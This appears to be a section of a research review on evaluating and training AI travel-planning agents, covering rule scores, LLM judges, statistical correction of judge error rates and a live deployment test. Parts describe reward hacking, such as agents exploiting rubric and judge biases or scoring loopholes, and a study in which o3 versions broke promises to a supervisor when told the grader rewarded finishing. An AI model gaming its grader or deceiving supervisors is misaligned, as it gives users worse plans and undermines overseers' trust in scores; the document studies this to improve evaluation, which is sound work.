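The rules alone put about 92% of pairs in the same order as the full score on minimal requests, and about 46% on free-form requests. The agreement is lower on free-form requests because none of the rules applied to those plans takes account of the user's wishes. They can check that a museum is open and that the day isn't too long, but not that a Harry Potter trail has anything to do with Harry Potter. Rules for general quality therefore can't replace checking a plan against the request, although a rule written for a particular request might do better.

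These figures compare *TripScore* with parts of itself, not with human ratings. Preference fit has the largest multiplier on free-form requests, so removing it was bound to change the ranking. The ablation couldn't show whether the LLM ratings matched what users wanted.

The 0.47 is more surprising, because preference fit adds at most 0.1 to the total on minimal requests. But the systems' scores were very close. In the earlier version of the paper, the feasible plans of 16 out of 24 systems averaged between 2.86 and 2.91. With gaps that small, a tenth of a point can reorder the ranking, and a different sample of requests might too.

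### Training on rules alone

A score that works fairly well for comparing agents can fail as a training target, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. *TripScore* left the LLM judge's ratings out of training and used only the rules, out of concern that an agent would learn to exploit the judge.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to imitate feasible plans written by GPT-5.4. For reinforcement learning, this model wrote eight plans for each request, and training made the plans that scored above the group's average more likely. In a separate experiment, they had the imitation-trained model write five plans for each request and trained it further on the best one.

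In the table, the share of feasible plans is the product of the paper's two pass rates. The last two columns show how often experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan when both plans were feasible and all three experts agreed.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Feasible, minimal | Feasible, free-form | GPT-5.4 preferred, minimal | GPT-5.4 preferred, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35% | 35% | 70.1% | 78.5% |
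| Imitation | 77% | 65% | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then best of five | 79% | 65% | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 71% | 47.7% | 51.3% |

The full *TripScore* formula ranked the four versions in the same order as the experts did, on both types of request. This is good evidence that training on the rules hadn't made the score misleading, because the experts' judgments shouldn't have improved if the agent had only learned to exploit the rules.

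Most of the improvement came from imitation, though. GPT-5.4 was both the teacher and the opponent, so a model that copied it perfectly would reach 50%. Reinforcement learning added the last seven points on minimal requests and ten on free-form ones. If each comparison used around 150 pairs, chance could easily produce a seven-point difference. The average score of the feasible plans barely changed, going from 2.86 to 2.89 on minimal requests and from 3.56 to 3.52 on free-form ones. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made more plans feasible, and it is less clear that it improved the feasible ones.

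Rules can also have loopholes. *TripScore*'s rule on grouping nearby places penalises a journey between consecutive stops only if it is among the longest 20% of distances between any two places in the plan. A three-day Lisbon trip might have four stops on each of the first two days and only a distant village on the third. The nine places form 36 pairs, and the eight longest all include the village. Those pairs fill the whole 20%, so the plan can zigzag across Lisbon on the first two days without losing points. Nothing suggests that the trained agent found this loophole, but an agent that writes thousands of plans could find it by chance.

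The form of the score affects learning too. *Planner-R1* (2025) trained agents on TravelPlanner's constraints and compared all-or-nothing scores with scores that gave partial credit. Partial credit especially helped an 8-billion-parameter model, while a 32-billion-parameter model did well with either. A small model seldom writes a plan that passes every rule, so an all-or-nothing score gives it few successes to learn from.

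### Training on a judge's scores

*DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does use an LLM judge in the training loop, to train a planner for the business-travel app of the ride-hailing company DiDi. The judge first checks whether an itinerary is feasible and meets the user's requirements, and scores it 0 if it fails. If it passes, the judge compares it with every search result the agent received, and gives it a 1 only if it matches them all.

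The same judge scored many of the tests, so higher scores from it alone would be weak evidence that the plans had improved. But human raters also checked samples, and they passed a plan only if it met all seven of their criteria. Their pass rate for Qwen3-32B was 38% before training, 66% after imitation and 82% after reinforcement learning, an improvement that a loophole in the judge can't explain. In live use, the planner did worst on personalised requirements, which it met 76.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% for completeness. An all-or-nothing score may contribute to this, because once a plan passes, making it suit Ana better doesn't raise its score.

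Marks on a finer scale have a different weakness, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call discriminative collapse. As an agent improves, its plans become more alike and the judge gives them nearly the same mark. A common training method, GRPO, then measures each mark against the others in its group:

advantage = (plan's mark − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four plans score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The best one has an advantage of 1.41. If the plans instead score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, the best one still has an advantage of 1.41, so training reinforces it just as strongly, even though its lead of 0.01 may be noise.

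Zhang and colleagues replaced the marks with a knockout tournament. The agent writes 16 plans, and the judge compares one of them with each of the other 15 to set the seeding. All 16 then go through knockout rounds. This takes 30 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. On travel tasks, the agent's win rate against a stronger model's answers was 16.4% after imitation, still 16.4% after training on marks, and 41.8% after training on tournaments. For multi-day trips, the closest task to the plans discussed here, the three figures were 7.1%, 8.6% and 21.0%.

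*TripScore* compared LLM judges and found almost no difference between scoring plans individually and choosing between pairs. The choice of method can still matter in training, because an agent has to learn from small differences between a few similar plans, whereas an evaluator can average out noise over hundreds of requests.

The advantage of tournaments may still be smaller than it looks. The tournament judge was also given the agent's reasoning and searches, while the judge that gave marks was given only the answers. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the final test. Zhang and colleagues report that the LLM verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time. The verdicts that differed could still favour the agent trained with that judge. Reporting the other test judge's results separately would be a simple check.

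### When the score rises and quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by exploiting a bias in the scoring, while true quality stays level or falls. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to plans with more description, an agent can raise its score by writing longer paragraphs about the same tiring trip. This bias is harmless when the plans being compared are equally wordy, but during training it can become the easiest way to raise the score.

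The clearest measurements come from medical and scientific questions. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an agent trained on one judge's scores while a stronger judge marked the same answers independently. The training score kept rising, but the independent score peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one test. The fall suggests that the agent was learning to exploit the training judge, because a judge that was merely generous would have inflated all the scores equally.

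*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward hacking happens when a judge scores answers against a checklist for each question. It compares the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited checklist items on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

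The judges often gave credit when an answer met only part of an item. In travel, this would mean marking "a quiet hotel near the river" as met when the hotel is near the river but noisy. Splitting such items in two should help.

Even with the stronger judge, models that compared the answers without a checklist preferred those from before training. The trained agent's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that their checklists mostly rewarded answers for including things. A travel checklist with a museum, a cruise and a seafood dinner could have the same effect, because adding another stop never loses the agent a tick. Checklists for plans should therefore also list things to leave out, such as a fourth museum.

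One remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, leaves out a random part of the checklist at each step so that the training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training. Developers can also stop training early, but they need a measure that played no part in training to decide when. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the weak judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the training score peaked at or near the end.

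### Agents that learn to please the grader

An agent can learn to exploit a scoring error without any notion of a grader, because some habits earn more points. A more capable model may work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

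They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from early in training, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% for the copy whose grader was said to reward finishing and 9% for the other. The late version's honesty depended far more on the documents' description of the grader than the early version's did.

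The tendency to side with the grader also grew on coding-style tasks, though more on some than on others. The study didn't test travel planners, which are often much smaller models with far less training, and safety training might change the result. But the same difficulty would arise with a planner, because one that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the traveller as long as the grader rewards what the traveller wants.

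Developers can look for requests where the score conflicts with what the traveller wants. Under *TripScore*'s rules, a plan loses points for ending every day at the same viewpoint, as Ana wants, or for including Ben's eleven-hour days. A developer could send the agent a few hundred such requests before and after training and count how often it does as the traveller asks. If the count falls, training has taught the agent to put the score ahead of the traveller. Ana would get the wrong plan whether the agent is reasoning about its grader or has only picked up a habit, and the test wouldn't show which is happening.

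## Checking the evaluator against real users

Rules, LLM judges and reward models all predict what a traveller would think of a plan. To check these predictions, researchers have to ask some travellers about plans for their own trips and compare their answers with the predictions. The comparison also shows how often an automatic evaluator makes each kind of mistake, and researchers can use these error rates to correct the success rates it estimates.

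### Collecting verdicts for the check

An automatic evaluator's agreement with outside raters doesn't show whether the user would agree with it. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, with ties included, outside raters agreed with the LLM judges 59.0% of the time but with each other only 47.4% of the time. This was partly because the raters often called a tie and the judges rarely did. The judges look at least as reliable as people on this test, but the test didn't include the user's opinion.

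Agreement between LLM judges is even weaker evidence, because they can agree with one another and still differ from people. Zhang and colleagues asked people and five language models which facts about a user should influence an answer. The models agreed strongly with one another but picked 20–40% more facts than people did. People also judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges mostly rated them better.

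A sound check has six steps:

1. Keep some travellers out of everything used to build the evaluator, including the wording of its prompt. If the evaluator learns from a person's choices, test it on other choices by the same person. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, split each annotator's 100 judgments this way, with 40 as possible examples for the model and 60 for the test.
2. Draw the pairs of plans at random from those the evaluator will score, so that the check covers the same agents and kinds of trip.
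3. Fix the model, settings and prompt, then record a verdict on each pair without showing the evaluator the traveller's choice. Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models can change without a new version name, so the check needs repeating from time to time.
4. Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected plans separately.
5. Use those counts to correct the rate from the full test, and give an interval for the result.
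6. Report the evaluator's accuracy for individual travellers and for groups, as well as the average.

### A check on 100 plans

Shen and colleagues also used their 100 hand-ranked plans by DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-mini to test a combined rule, which accepts an agent's plan if either the LLM judge or the reward model prefers it. They report precision, which is the share of the plans an evaluator preferred to the real itinerary that people preferred too, and recall, which is the share of the plans people preferred that the evaluator also found. The counts in this table are inferred from those percentages:

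| Agent's plan counts as better if preferred by | Plans counted | Correctly counted | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 18 | 13 | 8 | 72.2% | 61.9% |
| Reward model | 19 | 11 | 10 | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Either one | 31 | 19 | 2 | 61.3% | 90.5% |

These counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages, and they include 21 plans that people preferred. Doubling every count would also fit, but the LLM judge would then have preferred 36 of the 100 plans. On the full test, the judge preferred about 20% of these three agents' plans and the reward model about 19%, so the smaller counts are much more likely.

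Shen and colleagues used the either-one rule for their headline result because it had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That makes sense if the aim is to find good plans and miss as few as possible. But the headline result is a rate, so its accuracy depends on the total number of plans counted as good. The rule counted 31 when only 21 were good, about 1.5 times as many. The LLM judge alone missed more good plans but came closer to the right total, because the five plans it wrongly counted as good partly offset the eight it missed.

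A stricter rule that accepted a plan only if both evaluators preferred it would have accepted six plans, and people agreed on five of them. The rule would have been fairly precise but would have missed 16 of the 21 good plans.

Shen and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for scoring only a small number of plans by hand, but their own automatic scores depend on a small hand-ranked sample, which is the study's only evidence of how often the evaluators are right. Checking thousands of automatic verdicts against a few human ones is sensible, but the sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With only 21 true cases, the 95% interval for the either-one rule's recall runs from about 71% to 97%. The rankings also came from people who would not be taking the trips, because the benchmark has no real travellers.

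### Correcting a judge's success rate

If an evaluator's error rates are known, a formula can estimate the true success rate from the one it reports. The formula uses sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of unsuccessful plans that the evaluator rejects. In the 100-plan check, people did not prefer 79 of the agents' plans, and the either-one rule rejected 67 of those, a specificity of 84.8%.

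The observed rate includes successes that the evaluator found and failures that it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

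If the either-one rule rates 16% of a new agent's plans above the real itineraries, the corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.848 − 1) ÷ (0.905 + 0.848 − 1), or about 1%. The correction is this large because the rule wrongly accepts 15% of unsuccessful plans, so an agent that never beat the real itinerary would still appear to beat it 15% of the time.

The corrected rate is itself uncertain, because the error rates come from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, its standard error is:

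√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ÷ *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* judged plans and *t* is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ plans that people rejected, and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ plans that they preferred. For the 16% example, with 703 judged plans, the 95% interval is 0% to about 11%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 79 rejected plans in the check, so judging another 10,000 plans with the evaluator would hardly narrow the interval. Extra human verdicts would help more, particularly on plans that people are likely to reject.

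### Applying the correction to TripTailor

The hand-written workflow in *TripTailor* has a headline score of 16.2%, but correcting that to 1% would go too far. The score counts only plans that also passed every rule. The either-one rule could therefore wrongly accept a plan only if it was among the 63.3% that passed. Allowing for this gives:

corrected score = (reported score − 0.152 × share that passed) ÷ 0.753

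| System | Passed all rules | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 5.6% |

The workflow no longer leads once the scores are corrected. Far more of its plans passed the rules, so the evaluators had more chances to accept a plan wrongly. The interval for its corrected score is roughly 2% to 16%, so it may still be the best system, but the reported scores are poor evidence for that.

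The correction assumes that the evaluators have the same error rates on every system's plans, including those of the workflow, which was not in the 100-plan check. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. The paper measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates can reverse the comparison and produce an interval that makes the wrong answer look certain.

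Suppose, for example, that two agents each beat the reference plan 20% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 90% for Agent A and 80% for Agent B, perhaps because B writes more attractive descriptions. The observed rates are then 26% for A and 34% for B. If the evaluator corrects both with the average specificity of 85%, they become 14.7% and 25.3%, so the correction widens the false gap between the agents from 8 points to almost 11.

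Each agent's plans therefore need their own human verdicts. The 100-plan check had about 33 plans per agent and perhaps seven true cases each, far too few to estimate separate error rates. The rates probably differ, because the LLM judge and the reward model ranked GPT-4o and o1-mini in opposite orders.

### Combining a few human verdicts with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference takes another approach. It starts from the travellers' verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

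estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all plans − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose 24% of 200 travellers prefer an agent's plan. The judge picks it in 33% of those 200 cases, but in only 30% of 5,000 cases overall. The sample seems to contain slightly more good plans than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls from 24% to 21%. The judge's tendency to overrate the agent's plans cancels out because it raises both of the judge's rates.

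A newer version, PPI++, sets λ according to how useful the judge is, and a useless judge gets a λ near 0. If the judge has scored a very large number of plans, and the correlation between its verdicts and people's is ρ, each human verdict is worth about 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) verdicts without a judge. When people choose each of two plans equally often, and so does the judge, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

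| Judge agrees with people | 100 human verdicts are worth about |
|---|---|
| 60% | 104 |
| 68% | 116 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 90% | 278 |

The 68% row is realistic for judging chatbot answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. The LLM judges in *TripScore* agreed with travel specialists on at most about 60% of pairs, so adding thousands of the judges' verdicts would save almost no human work.

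The older correction needs an even better judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when it gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human verdicts alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the true rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

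The two methods also depend on different assumptions. The older correction still works if the human sample has an unusually high share of good plans, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference allows the error rates to differ between agents, but for each agent it needs a human sample that represents the plans under test. A sample of enthusiastic volunteers with easy trips could bias the estimate.

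Recent work extends prediction-powered inference to more practical situations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for a whole query, and tests it on a live product. A plan has a similar structure if travellers rate single days or activities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets earlier verdicts determine which two models people compare next, so an evaluator can focus human effort on agents that are hard to tell apart. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels a study needs for a given precision.

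### How accurate an evaluator could be

Human verdicts contain noise, so even a perfect evaluator would sometimes disagree with them. The highest agreement it could reach is called the noise ceiling. *TripScore* uses this idea to argue that its formula is better than its 60.3% agreement with the specialists suggests.

The argument supposes that each pair of plans has one right answer: plan A, plan B or neither. A specialist gives the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the two wrong answers at random. Two specialists agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake. They agreed 71.7% of the time, so:

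0.717 = *r*² + (1 − *r*)² ÷ 2

This gives *r* = 0.839, which means that a typical specialist is right 83.9% of the time. The formula's own accuracy, *q*, then follows from how often it agreed with the specialists:

0.603 = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ 2

The result is *q* = 0.689. The researchers conclude that the formula reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling, since 68.9 ÷ 83.9 is 0.821.

They support the model by showing that it predicts all three specialists will agree about 59% of the time, which matches the observed 59.0%. But a model in which some pairs have no right answer fits just as well. For example, all specialists might agree on 474 of 1,000 pairs, while on the other 526, 48% of specialists prefer one plan, 48% prefer the other and 4% reject both. Any two specialists would then agree on 71.7% of the pairs, and all three on 59.0%. In this case more than half the pairs have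 no right answer, and the specialists disagree because their preferences differ, as Ana's and Ben's do, not because anyone is making mistakes.

The calculation also has a problem unrelated to taste. The equation for *q* describes agreement with one specialist, but the 60.3% measures agreement with the majority of three. Under the model's assumptions, a majority is right about 96% of the time. Using that figure gives *q* = 0.62, so label noise lowers the measured accuracy by only about two points, not nine.

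Expressing the result as a share of the ceiling makes it look even better. The model assumes three possible answers, but the comparison left out pairs where the majority chose "neither", so a coin toss would be right half the time. Putting 50% into *TripScore*'s equations gives a coin toss 66% of the human ceiling, which makes the formula's 82.1% much less impressive.

A direct measurement would avoid most of these assumptions. A fourth specialist could judge the same pairs, and their answers could be compared with the majority of the other three. If they agreed 75% of the time, the formula's 60.3% would leave a lot of room for improvement.

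For fit to the user, a better ceiling on the evaluator's accuracy comes from how consistently travellers repeat their own choices. Suppose travellers see the same two plans a week later and make the same choice 85% of the time. If each traveller has a stable preference but sometimes chooses against it by mistake, the chance *s* that a choice matches the preference satisfies *s*² + (1 − *s*)² = 0.85, so *s* is about 0.92. An evaluator that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would match about 92% of their recorded choices. This calculation assumes there is one right answer, which is far more reasonable for a single traveller than across different travellers, although some will change their minds during the week.

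### Results for each traveller

Average accuracy can hide large differences between travellers. Suppose 200 travellers each make ten choices between two plans, and a judge predicts 70% of all the choices correctly. It might be right 70% of the time for every traveller, or 90% of the time for two-thirds of them and 30% of the time for the rest, which is worse than random guessing. In the second case, a developer who relied on the judge would usually give a third of the travellers the plan they like less.

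Individual results also vary by chance. If each traveller makes ten choices, a judge that is equally accurate for everyone would predict four or fewer correctly for about 5% of travellers, and nine or ten for about 15%. The standard deviation of the individual accuracies would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 30 for the uneven judge. An evaluator should therefore compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance before concluding that a judge fails certain people. The evaluator should also calculate the interval for the average by resampling travellers, not single choices, because ten choices by Ana give less information about other people than one choice each by ten travellers.

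Automatic judges may be least accurate for people with unusual tastes. He et al. collected 4,200 choices between chatbot answers from 32 trained annotators and had language models imitate each annotator from a few examples. The models were up to 9.9 points more accurate than a judge with no personal information. Annotators' spoken explanations helped most, while records of how they used the screen often made the predictions worse. The models were less accurate for people whose choices differed from the consensus and for those who often chose "neutral". If the same is true for travel, a judge that seems accurate on average could be least accurate for someone like Ana.

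These annotators chose answers to questions that weren't their own, so the study tests whether a model can learn a person's habits as a rater. A travel version should ask people to explain a few choices between plans for their own trips, then test whether the explanations help predict their other choices.

Results for groups need less data per person. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators of a Chinese AI assistant against real users' feedback and behaviour, with and without a profile of each user. The profile includes age, region, education and how freely the person gives likes and dislikes. The study also ensured that certain groups, including adolescents and rural users, each made up at least 10% of the test cases. A travel evaluator could do the same for families with small children or people who can't manage stairs. Recording how generously people rate is also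 useful, because most users in the dataset seldom or never gave feedback, and a few habitual critics could otherwise have a large effect on the results.

### What a live test adds

A live product can collect far more of users' verdicts on their own plans than any panel can. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter planner on the *TripScore* rules and compared it with the commercial model that had been serving their travel app. Users accepted 16.1% of the new planner's 113,783 itineraries and 7.35% of the old model's 425,784. Among plans that met the user's stated constraints, the acceptance rates were 32.6% and 18.9%, so the new planner's lead doesn't come only from meeting those constraints more often. The company has since switched all its users to the new planner.

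This is the strongest evidence in travel research that training on a score made plans more acceptable to the people who asked for them. The gap of nearly nine points is far too large to be sampling error, even allowing for users who generated many itineraries. But acceptance also depends on things other than the quality of the plan, such as speed. In the benchmark tests, the trained planner took about 15 seconds per plan, compared with 25 for GPT-5.4. If it was also faster than the model it replaced, some users may have accepted a plan they would otherwise have given up waiting for.

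The rates are also shares of itineraries, so they don't show how many users found a plan they liked. If every user kept generating plans until one was acceptable, a rate of 7.35% would mean about 14 attempts per user on average, and a rate of 16.1% about six. The new planner would then have saved users time without increasing the number who ended up with a plan they liked. Alternatively, users may have made the same number of attempts as before, with more of them finding an acceptable plan. Reporting the share of users who accepted at least one plan, and how many attempts they needed, would distinguish between these explanations.

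The test compares two planners and doesn't directly check the *TripScore* formula. The researchers could use the same data to check it by scoring the accepted and rejected itineraries for the same user and trip, then counting how often the accepted one scores higher. With more than 500,000 itineraries, they could also compare the formula's accuracy on short and long trips, or on typed requests and ticked preferences. A rejected draft may simply have come first, so the analysis would have to allow for the order in which the user saw the plans.

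Users accept a plan before the trip, when they have only read it. Ana might accept a plan because the viewpoint sounds good, then spend the morning waiting because the trams are full. She might accept one as a rough draft and change half of it, or never go to Lisbon. *AlterAtlas* similarly describes its expert study as a judgment of plan quality, not of whether trips succeeded.

To learn how trips went, the company could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them after they return. It should ask which visits they made, what they skipped and why, and whether they would take the same trip again. Unhappy travellers may be less willing to reply, so the company should record how many people from each planner's group answered. If the new planner's users accept more plans but skip just as many visits, the score has probably made plans more appealing to read without making them easier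 to follow.
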